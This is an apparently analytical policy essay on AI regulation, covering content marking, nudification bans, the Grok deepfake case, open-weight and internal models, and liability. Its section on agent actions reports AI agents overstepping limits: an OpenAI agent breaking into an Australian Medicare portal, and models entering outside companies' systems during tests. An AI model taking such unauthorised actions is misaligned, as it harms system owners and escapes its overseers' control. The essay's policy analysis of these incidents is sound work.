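A 200-word passage with 130 green words scores about 4.2, which unwatermarked text would reach by chance roughly once in 90,000 passages. If a paraphrase brings the count down to 115, the score falls to 2.1. Unwatermarked text would reach that about once in 60 passages, so a teacher who relied on a score that low would soon accuse an innocent pupil.

Signed metadata is a record attached to a file, stating for instance which system made a picture and when. The software computes a hash of the picture, adds it to the record and signs the record with a private key that only the company holds. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the record hasn't been altered, and compare the hash with the picture to check that the picture hasn't been either. C2PA, the best-known standard, can also record later edits.

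This makes metadata hard to forge but easy to lose. A screenshot copies the picture without the metadata, and platforms often discard it when they compress an upload. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with such metadata to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that the video was not real.

Watermarks survive screenshots better, but determined people can remove them. Miotti and Wasil call robust watermarking impossible, citing a 2023 proof by a team at Harvard. The proof assumes that an attacker can make small random changes to the content and judge whether each new version is still good. By repeating this, the attacker gradually moves away from the marked original without lowering the quality. Those assumptions seem realistic for pictures. In a contest at the NeurIPS 2024 conference, the winning team removed about 96% of the watermarks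 with very little damage to the images. Someone can also make a genuine photograph look fake by copying a watermark onto it.

Even a perfect mark would do little for the victim of a sexual deepfake. Miotti and Wasil note that many sites that distribute these images openly say that AI made them. Marks mainly help people who want to know where a picture came from, such as newspaper editors or platforms sorting millions of uploads. A missing mark doesn't show whether a picture is real, because the picture may come from a generator that never added one.

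### Marking laws in California, the EU and China

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, requires developers to build in watermarking and provenance tools, according to LawAI. A 2025 amendment moved the law's start date to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's rules began to apply. The EU's 2026 amendments gave generators already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, as Jarovsky explains. China's rules have applied since 1 September 2025.

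| | California SB 942 | EU AI Act, Article 50 | China's labelling measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must add hidden marks? | Makers of generators with over 1 million monthly users | Providers of generators of any size | Services that generate content for the public |
| What must they mark? | Images, video and audio | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video, audio and text |
| Is a visible label compulsory? | No, but users must have the option | Yes, for deepfakes | Yes, where content could mislead the public |
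| Must platforms look for marks? | Large platforms, from 1 January 2027 | Not under this article | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $5,000 per violation per day | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Depends on other Chinese laws |

The EU requires the provider to add a machine-readable mark and the deployer to add a visible label. Providers' marks must be effective, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". That qualification is necessary because people can remove every known watermark, but any company whose marks fail will also cite it first in its defence. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) adds that chatbots must tell users they are not human.

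China's rules require the most of platforms. A platform that finds a hidden mark must label the post as AI-made. If it finds no mark but the user says that AI made the content, it must label the post as possibly AI-made. If the platform itself detects signs of AI, it must label the post as suspected AI content. This is a sensible way to handle uncertain evidence, and it means that platforms check for the marks. A user may ask for content without a visible label, but the service must then keep a record for at least six months. Such records could help police find fraudsters or a government find its critics.

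California will require large platforms to read and display provenance data from next year. The EU should do the same, because the public learns nothing from a mark that the platform deletes on upload, even though the developer paid to add it. None of the three laws can ensure that an open-weight generator's output is marked if the person running the generator removes the code that adds the marks.

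### Bans on nudification tools

The EU's ban on making sexual images of people without their consent goes further than marking and comes closest to the supply-chain proposal. Euronews (2026) quotes Michael McNamara, one of the lawmakers who negotiated it, saying there was a perceived gap in how EU law dealt with deepfakes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) fills that gap with two tests for providers. A provider breaks the law if it offers a system intended to make such images. It also breaks the law if its system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes.

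The second test matters more because it covers general image editors whose makers never meant them to undress anyone. The preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abuse. A provider must also respond when people report a way around its safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably make such images much less likely, so the standard will rise as methods improve.

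The ban on use is narrower, applying only to deployers who set out to make the prohibited material. The AI Act does not count someone using AI for private purposes as a deployer, so a boy who uses an AI tool at home to undress a classmate in a photo is subject to criminal law but not to the AI Act, which covers the company that gave him the tool. Consensual images remain legal, as do clothes-fitting apps that reveal no intimate parts.

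NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online on 2 December, the first day of the ban, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament. The leading sites drew over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. The one site that had gone offline was governed by Estonian law. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but this suggests that the ban works best on companies within the EU's reach.

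For the others, the EU will need help from companies that connect the sites with their users. The European Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudification tools. A site will have far fewer customers if it loses access to app stores, search engines and advertisers.

The ban covers any AI system that someone places on the market or puts into service, whether or not it has a name and a download page. This is broader than The Next Web's reading, which is that the ban is aimed at apps and so misses the tools on Hugging Face. The harder problem is finding a responsible provider when the builder is an anonymous volunteer.

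Britain is taking a similar route. Digital Watch reports that the government is legislating to ban nudification tools and regulate AI chatbots, and The Next Web expected the nudification ban by the end of 2026. Ofcom had already fined one nudification site by January, but for lacking proper age checks, so the site could have added them and continued making fake nude images of adults.

Australia's government announced in September 2025 that it would restrict nudification apps. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not ban the tools themselves.

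### The Grok case

Grok's sexualised images tested all these rules at once, because one corporate group had developed the model, offered the chatbot and owned the platform where the images appeared. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) dates the start of the problem to late December 2025, when Grok's picture editing reached users. X users could have Grok alter a photograph of a real person with a short request, and the altered pictures spread on the platform.

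In an early measurement reported by Computer Weekly, AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. People in "minimal attire" appeared in 53% of the sample, and 81% of them presented as women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated three million sexualised images, and 23,000 that appeared to show children, over eleven days around the new year. It scaled up these figures from a sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million. One image in 200 appeared to show a child, or about 100 in the sample, so sampling error alone could move the 23,000 estimate by a fifth in either direction.

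Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, treats the estimate of 23,000 images as a minimum and calls all of them child sexual abuse material. An estimate of this kind is not a minimum, and a court might not accept that label for every picture. The other figures don't measure crimes either, since some pictures of people in swimwear are lawful and researchers can't see who consented. Even so, if only 1% of the three million images were unlawful, that would be 30,000 in less than two weeks.

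Governments responded quickly. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain and opened an investigation on 12 January. Malaysia's nationwide restriction on Grok took effect the same day, according to a photograph in Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026). The European Commission followed on 26 January. Regulators had to choose laws based on which part of the business they wanted to reach.

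| Part of the business | Law | Authority | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X as a platform | UK Online Safety Act | Ofcom | Open since 12 January; limited in October to illegal content and complaints |
| X as a platform | EU Digital Services Act | European Commission | Open since 26 January |
| Grok's development and deployment | UK data protection law | Information Commissioner's Office | Investigation opened on 3 February |
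| Standalone Grok app | UK Online Safety Act | Ofcom | Could not investigate the creation of illegal images |
| Grok as an AI system | EU AI Act ban | AI Office and national authorities | Applies since 2 December |

The fourth row shows why platform law was not enough. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act covers pictures that users share or find through a search. The Act generally does not cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet, unless the picture is pornographic, in which case the main duty is to check the user's age. Ofcom could therefore investigate how X handled an illegal image made by Grok, but not the standalone app for making the same image.

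Data protection law filled some of the gap. The Information Commissioner's Office is examining whether X and xAI processed personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful images. This law applies to the developer because a photograph of an identifiable woman is her personal data, whatever the company does with it.

X announced restrictions on Grok in January. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that Grok would stop undressing real people only where this was illegal, so the protection depended on local law. A *Wired* investigation, described in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), found that dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's website in June. Those images might have predated the restrictions,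 but guides to evading them were also circulating. SpaceX, by then the parent company, put its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in its stock-market filing.

Ofcom also ran a behavioural audit in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. By October, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) had found that some unverified accounts could see age-restricted pornography. X fixed the fault at once, and it was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the case. After nine months, Ofcom had issued no provisional finding on the main question, and it promised another update before the end of the year.

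Vergnolle thinks Europe should enforce its existing laws before adding more. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services each year. X produced three such reports without mentioning Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She also cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

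She has a strong case about X. British law also required a new risk assessment before any significant change to the service, and adding a picture editor to a social network was surely one. But neither platform law was written for an app that makes a picture for a single user, which the new AI Act ban covers. Europe needed the new rule for the Grok app and better enforcement of its existing rules for X.

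### What a second safeguard is worth

Overlapping rules are most useful when safeguards fail for different reasons. Suppose a generator blocks 95% of abusive requests, and a platform's filter catches 80% of the pictures that get through. If the failures are unrelated, 1% of attempts end in a published picture, compared with 5% without the filter.

The Grok case is a reason not to count on that result. The same group ran the generator and the platform, and the safeguards on both appear to have been weak at the same time. If the managers who understaff one team also understaff the other, the second safeguard may add almost no protection. A regulator should worry more about a group that controls every level than about a chatbot maker whose images must pass through someone else's filter.

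Overlap also makes it easier to shift blame. X blamed the users who wrote the prompts, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*. Defenders of Hugging Face say safeguards belong in the model, while the volunteer who adapts a model can say its developer should have trained it better. The law should give each party the duties it can perform, rather than a vague duty shared by all. Developers can clean training data and train models to refuse harmful requests, hosts can monitor accounts, platforms can remove pictures, and cloud companies can cut off sites that others have reported.

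Some duplication will remain. X has had to answer Ofcom, the Information Commissioner and the European Commission about much the same events, and the AI Act ban now adds another set of authorities. The EU's regulation requires countries to respect the rule against punishing someone twice for the same offence, but several agencies can still ask for the same documents. Ofcom and the Information Commissioner already work together on Grok, and a shared file of evidence would spare a company repeated requests. It would also let each regulator see whether the company had told the others that someone else was responsible.

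## What falls between the three levels?

Four sets of authorities can now question X about Grok's pictures, but no AI law clearly applies to an AI agent that breaks into a government website while its developer is still testing it. Rules on synthetic media depend on content, most rules on developers depend on size and release, and rules on compute depend on large clusters. Some harms fall outside all three because they come from small models, downloaded copies, unreleased models, or actions that produce no content to remove. Military uses are a separate case because legislators have often deliberately exempted them.

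### Small models

Stable Diffusion, the image generator that the start-up Stability AI helped release in 2022, shows how little compute a harmful model can need. Training the first version took about 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, according to the model description on Replicate, a site that runs AI models for customers. The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000* adds that the team used 256 chips, which would have finished in about 24 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second. If the chips achieved 30% of that:

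150,000 × 3,600 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10^22 FLOP

This is 1/200 of the EU's upper threshold, 1/2,000 of the American one, and half the 10^23 FLOP at which the EU usually starts to treat a model as general-purpose. The estimate assumes that the chips ran at 30% of full speed, but even at full speed they would have reached only about 1/60 of the EU's upper threshold.

Adapting such a model to one person takes far less compute. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) describes a method called LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on file. With as few as 20 pictures of the person, this takes 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A card running at 10^14 operations a second would perform about 9 × 10^16 operations in that time. Even MIRI's proposed treaty would monitor only training runs at least 100,000 times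 larger.

Hawkins and his co-authors found almost 35,000 downloadable variants made to depict identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 variants the researchers examined closely, 96% depicted women, and the targets included Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. The researchers relied on names, tags and descriptions and generated no images, so the study does not show how many downloads led to sexual images.

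A person who makes one of these files is not a frontier developer and may never publish a picture. The TAKE IT DOWN Act lets a victim have an image removed, but not the file that produces more. The EU's ban applies to AI systems, and the uploader could argue that an add-on is only part of one. Legislators could close this gap by extending removal duties to model files, giving hosts 48 hours to take down a variant that depicts a real person without her consent. Hosts could find many of these files without waiting for a complaint, since Civitai's users had tagged theirs "Celebrity". Civitai has since updated its policy, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*. A removal duty would not stop people from swapping files in private groups, but it would make the files much harder to find.

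Biological design models also stay below the thresholds. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, generates DNA sequences. It has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so the short formula gives 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU's upper threshold. It probably isn't a general-purpose model either, because the European Commission's test requires a model to generate language, images or video. The 10^23 threshold for biological models in the 2023 American order would have covered it, but the order is no longer in force. Evo 2's developers voluntarily left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further.

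Bringing back the 10^23 threshold would catch many harmless university projects. The training data is a better trigger. A developer that trains a model on the genomes of dangerous pathogens should have to notify the government and test the result, whatever the model's size. Governments already keep lists of such pathogens for laboratory security, so the law would not need a new definition. Companies that make DNA to order should have to check both the sequences and the customers.

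Developers can also combine small models. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes six open models that together outperformed GPT-4o on one benchmark, although none of them had reached 10^26 operations in training. Harned thinks it is unclear how compute thresholds would apply to such a combination. If it counted as one model, the EU could designate it for its capabilities, but the American laws provide no such power.

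### Copies that outlive their developer's duties

After a developer publishes a model's weights, most of its legal duties concern a model it no longer controls. Copies remain even if the developer goes bankrupt. A person who runs one at home doesn't train a model or need a computing cluster, so the rules on model development and training compute don't cover them, and the law on synthetic media applies only if they use the copy to make or share something unlawful.

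How much this matters depends on how capable the downloadable, or open-weight, models are. Raschka measures how far they lag behind closed models by finding the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen, so the lag on private benchmarks may be a better guide to abilities that matter outside a test.

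Some of those abilities are already dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026). Mozilla makes open-source software, so it is hardly neutral, but it gives good examples of what a ban could harm. A New Zealand broadcaster is building speech models for te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa can diagnose a diseased cassava leaf on a phone with no signal. An American ban would also have left Kimi, a Chinese model, freely available.

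A better rule would require a developer that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model to warn the people who can prepare for it, such as software maintainers or DNA suppliers. The public may have only about three months before anyone can download a model with the same ability. Current audit and reporting schedules are too slow for this. Four lags of 93 days would pass between one Illinois audit and the next, and about two between the verifier's reports under the FRONTIER Act.

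Developers that plan to publish a model's weights should also have to test the model with its safeguards removed, because criminals will use that version. If the test reveals a serious danger, the developer can still keep the weights private.

### Models used inside the company

Raschka's figures leave out models that companies have not released. Developers use these models to write code, run experiments and operate their own networks, sometimes without the safeguards they would add for customers. The public sees no output, and rules that begin at release do not apply. The laws differ in how far they cover the time before release.

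| Law | Does it cover internal use before release? |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes: the safety framework must address it, and large developers send the state risk summaries |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes: the safety framework must address it |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Yes: large developers send the state risk summaries |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Yes: through the framework, incident reports and emergency orders |
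| EU AI Act | Partly: the main duties begin when a model reaches the market |

The EU has more power over unreleased models than the last row suggests. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can evaluate models before release. But Harned describes a way around the Act. A company could train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, never offer it in Europe, and use it to train a smaller model that it sells there. The Commission would count the compute used to generate private training data for the smaller model, but not the compute used to train the larger one. The Commission might still designate the smaller model for its capabilities, but the larger and probably more dangerous one would stay outside the Act's main duties.

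The American laws cover internal use mainly by having companies describe their own risks. A company has to report the test results for a particular model only when it releases that model. Legislators could require the company to send the regulator a confidential version of the report earlier, before giving the model access to the internet or to the company's own network. Companies save many versions of a model during training, and a report on each would be pointless, so the duty should apply only when a version is clearly more capable than the last one reported. The company would have to write most of the report anyway, so this would add little work.

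### When the harm is an action

An AI agent carries out a task by taking steps itself, such as running code or logging in to a website. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

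The agent retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected.

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
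| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach by this date, after reviewing billions of agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Government staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The government was also slow to process its inbox, but that accounts for little of the delay.

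None of the three levels deals well with this breach. The agent published no image that a platform could remove. The damage was far from catastrophic as SB 53 defines it, and because nobody was hurt, the breach would not count as a loss of control under California law. Regulators might use a compute threshold to identify OpenAI as a company to watch, but the threshold doesn't limit what an agent may do. Hacking laws don't fill the gap either, because they generally punish a person who breaks in knowingly, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant to.

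A 72-hour reporting deadline that began on 12 August would have expired 26 days before OpenAI's email. But under New York's or Illinois's law, the report would have gone to an American state, not Australia.

Other developers have had similar accidents. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The model had found information online and guessed login details, treating the companies as part of the exercise. This mistake is more likely in a test of hacking skill, but the Medicare agent was only researching health spending.

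Two changes would close most of the gap. First, any unauthorised access by an agent should be reportable, even if it harms nobody, and the company should have to tell both its regulator and the system's owner. Second, whoever runs an agent should pay for damage from its unauthorised access without the victim having to prove carelessness. The victim would struggle to prove it because the company holds nearly all the records.

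Shavell's conditions mostly favour liability here, because the damage is usually modest, the company can pay for it and the company knows more than anyone else about its agent. The weak point of liability is that harm can go undetected. Services Australia, which runs the portal, learned of the breach only from OpenAI's email, and OpenAI found it only by searching old records. The law should therefore require companies to keep logs of what their agents do, and reduce penalties for those that search the logs and promptly report what they find.

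### Does the research exemption cover escapes?

The European Commission may soon have to decide how much of this existing EU law covers. Its planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). They concern OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that attacked three organisations during testing. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies to its questions. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the EU's AI Office found them insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). One question is whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

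The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case point out that both companies were testing when the breaches occurred. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that reaches another company's servers has entered the real world, but that clause fits a planned trial, such as testing a system on real customers, better than an accident. The lawyers therefore have a reasonable argument if nobody had released the model. The Commission has a better argument if the company was already selling it, because the developer of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing and reducing its risks while it is on the market.

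If the Commission fines either company, the courts might take years to settle the point. EU legislators could settle it by ending the exemption whenever a model with systemic risk can reach computers outside its developer's control. Most academic research would stay exempt because it uses smaller models, and companies could keep their exemption by testing on isolated machines. Developers could still run realistic tests on the open internet, but they would have to assess the risks first.

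### Military and surveillance uses

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that governments have concentrated on whether AI could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon and have neglected how armies already use it for intelligence, surveillance and target selection. Their main examples are Gospel and Lavender, AI systems that, they write, contributed to many civilian deaths in Gaza. Neither is a foundation model, but they worry that commercial foundation models will take on similar work, and that personal data in the models' training sets could help an army find and target people.

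An army that adapts a commercial model for targeting makes no deepfakes and needs little extra compute. Lawmakers have also deliberately excluded much of this activity. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Khlaaf and her co-authors objected in 2024 that almost no model had reached the American compute threshold. Leading models now exceed it, but this has not extended the law to any military use.

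The paper proposes removing personal data from the training of commercial models and keeping military systems separate from those models. Removing the data would be expensive and would achieve less than intended. A model trained without data about real people would be useless for journalism or history, and an army could buy the missing data and add it later. Separation is more practical because a defence ministry can write it into its contracts. It would also protect the armed forces because, as the paper explains, commercial models give an adversary more ways to attack the systems built on them.

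Surveillance often needs no foundation model. LawAI reports that by 2023 American police had run nearly a million searches with Clearview AI, which matches faces against billions of photographs taken from the internet. Massachusetts restricts such searches by police, and some cities forbid their agencies to use facial recognition. These laws regulate the agency rather than the software. This is the right approach for armies too. A government can require a warrant for a search, or a human decision and a written record before a strike, without defining a frontier model.

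Where no such law exists, the limits depend on what the seller can negotiate. Anthropic asked the US government for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to The Next Web. Internationally, governments agreed in Geneva in November to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons but did not decide whether they would be binding, The Science Diplomat reported.

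Bias, privacy and job loss need laws outside these three levels. LawAI cites at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many incompatible, so lawmakers have to choose among them separately for lending, hiring and sentencing. States can adapt their existing privacy laws. For people who lose their jobs to AI, unemployment insurance and retraining matter more than any rule about models.

### Is a fourth target needed?

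Making deployment (any use of an AI system) a fourth target for regulation would cover agents, police searches and military systems, but also a bank's lending software and a hospital's appointment system. Existing laws treat banks, hospitals and armies differently for good reasons, and one statute for all of them would be either very vague or very long.

Agents are a stronger case. Almost anyone can turn a small open-weight model into an agent by adding software that lets it run code, and no frontier law or compute threshold would apply to the result. But a law aimed at all agents would cover a program that books restaurant tables as well as one that attacks a hospital. Unauthorised access is much easier to define than an agent. Legislators should therefore extend the downstream level to cover what AI systems do as well as what they produce, and make operators of any size responsible for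 those actions. This would be a substantial change, but it would not need a licence or a new regulator. Australia plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027 and could include such a rule.

The remaining gaps, apart from military and police use, exist mostly because current rules start too late or cover too few organisations. Amending those rules would be quicker than creating a fourth category and would cause fewer disputes about which category a company belongs to.

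Liability for agents depends on finding the operator. OpenAI came forward, but a criminal who runs an open-weight agent on rented computers will not. If untraceable agents begin to cause serious damage, governments may have to require agents to carry an identifier when they use other people's systems, as cars carry number plates. Websites could then refuse agents without one. Someone would have to issue the identifiers and check who operates each agent, and a separate law on agents would then be worth having.

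## Which government should regulate each level?

Identifiers for AI agents would be of little use if each American state issued its own, because an agent can reach computers in all fifty within a minute. But a school's rules on fake nudes of its pupils can work in a single town. The right level of government is less obvious for most AI rules, and depends on whether the harm crosses borders, whether companies can avoid the rule by moving, which governments have the expertise, and how much lawmakers still have to learn by trying different rules.

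### Reasons to move a rule up or down

Governments tend to neglect harm to people who can't vote for them. About 9% of Americans live in Texas, so if a model trained there helped someone start a pandemic, a legislature that had considered only Texans would have ignored roughly 91% of the harm to Americans and over 99% of the harm to the world. National rules therefore suit catastrophic risks better than state rules, and international ones would be better still if governments could agree on them.

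Companies can avoid some state rules by moving, but a state can often still regulate what they sell there. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers farmers had kept in very small pens, although nearly all of those farmers were in other states. A developer that moved to Texas would probably still have to follow California's rules for models it sold to Californians. It could more easily avoid a rule on training or internal use, because California has almost nothing to regulate if a developer has no staff, data centres or customers there.

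Expertise is a reason to give different tasks to different governments. Few people can judge whether a frontier model is safe, and fifty state agencies would have to compete with each other and with developers to hire them. A local detective or head teacher is much better placed than a federal office to deal with a boy who has made a deepfake of a classmate.

The need to experiment is the best argument for leaving rules to the states. New York set a shorter deadline for incident reports than California, Illinois added annual audits, and the sponsors of the federal FRONTIER Act then put both into their bill. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's decisions about how to apply SB 53 to matter in other states and abroad. But other governments can learn from an experiment only if someone publishes the results, and so far the states have published little about enforcement.

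California's SB 53 bars the state's cities from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### What to settle internationally

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) compares nine areas of AI policy using four reasons for countries to cooperate: harm across borders, companies moving to jurisdictions with weaker rules, countries' unequal capacity to regulate, and the need for systems to work together. The paper finds strong benefits from international cooperation in five areas and lower or mixed benefits in the other four.

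| Level | Strong benefits from international rules | Lower or mixed benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media | Content provenance | |
| Model development | Model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management protocols | Bias mitigation |
| Training compute | Oversight of compute providers | Chip distribution |
| Data | | Data privacy, data provenance |

International agreement would help more with chip rentals than with chip sales. A Chinese company that can't rent chips in one country may rent them in another, so customer checks work best if many countries require them. A few countries already control the supply of advanced chips, so a wider agreement on who may buy them would add less, and countries denied the chips would be unlikely to sign it. A treaty that capped training for everyone would need international cooperation, because no country could verify compliance alone.

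Regulating synthetic media across borders mainly requires a common format for marking it. A Californian platform can label a picture made in Seoul only if its software can read the Korean generator's mark. Countries don't need identical criminal laws for this, and an industry standard such as C2PA may help more than a treaty.

Governments should also share incident reports across borders, so that Australia, for example, would hear promptly of a breach like the one at Medicare. They could do this through a simple agreement to forward any report that concerns another country's systems.

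The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?* concludes that the four areas with lower or mixed benefits should stay with national governments or need less international coordination. That seems right for privacy and bias, where countries disagree about both goals and methods.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that the United States should concentrate on rules at home, though it does not oppose diplomacy, because opportunities for international agreement may be brief and a country with a working system is more likely to use them. It adds that private verifiers can operate across borders more easily than governments. The argument is persuasive for audits and model tests, since an American verifier could run the same tests in London. It is less persuasive for incident reports, which other countries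 already need, and it fails for a compute cap, which would hardly work in one country alone.

### How Congress came to argue about development and use

American states have passed most of the country's AI laws, so the main dispute in Washington is about pre-emption, or whether federal law should override state law. The earliest proposal was a ten-year moratorium on state laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It barely distinguished between kinds of AI law. Its supporters offered to shorten it to five years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

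California, New York and Illinois all enacted their frontier laws after the vote. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws. A moratorium would have blocked the laws that Congress later borrowed from.

Republicans were circulating new pre-emption language by November 2025, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Congress left the language out of that year's defence bill, and President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December instead.

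An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one uses lawsuits and federal funding to pressure states. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband funding. The government can argue in court that a state law interferes with interstate commerce, though the pork case makes that harder. It can also argue that a disclosure law violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak, which is a more serious threat to laws like California's.

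The order also called for a federal law that would let states regulate child safety and their own use of AI. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", while keeping some state authority (Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). Almost any AI law burdens someone, so the effect would depend on who decides which burdens are undue.

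Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a clearer division in June. Their discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still have regulated how people used a model after its release and kept general laws, such as fraud and negligence laws.

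Leaving training to federal law and uses to state law has some logic, because a model is trained once and then sold in every state, so fifty sets of training rules could conflict, whereas its uses differ from place to place. But the draft banned far more state law than it replaced. Its federal safety duties began at 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue, while its ban on state rules covered models of any size. The draft also counted anyone who fine-tuned a model as a developer. A state could therefore have outlawed sharing sexual deepfakes, but might not have been allowed to require developers of small image generators to remove abuse images from their training data.

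### Three state laws at the boundary

Three California laws show how hard it is to separate development from use. SB 53 covers the safety of frontier models. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. SB 942 requires providers of large image, video and audio generators to mark the output.

The June draft would have pre-empted SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework, because it defined development to include deciding before release whether a model was safe enough. It is less clear whether the draft would have pre-empted the report that SB 53 requires when a model is released, because the draft preserved state rules on activities "upon or after" deployment. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office listed the frontier laws of all three states as "federalized",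 and that the draft did not distinguish this from pre-emption.

Internal use would have been harder to classify. The draft's general definition of "deploy" required a developer to make a model available to a third party, but the definition in the pre-emption section did not mention third parties. Under that second definition, a company that gave an unreleased model to its own engineers had arguably deployed it. If a court agreed, states could have continued to regulate internal use. The developer would have replied that its engineers were still testing the model, and the draft did not make clear whether that counted as deployment.

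AB 2013 also falls partly on each side of the line, because it requires a company to publish information about training when it offers the product to the public. Trahan's office thought the draft would displace the law, but a state could have argued that AB 2013 regulates what a company tells its customers and doesn't limit the data the company may train on.

Whether the draft displaced SB 942's watermark rules might have depended on how a company added its watermarks. Many generators use separate software to add a watermark each time they make a picture, which looks like use. Others learn to produce the mark during training, which looks like development. Trahan's office expected the draft to displace the watermark part of the law. It would be odd to treat two companies with the same legal duty differently because one had put the mark in the model's parameters.

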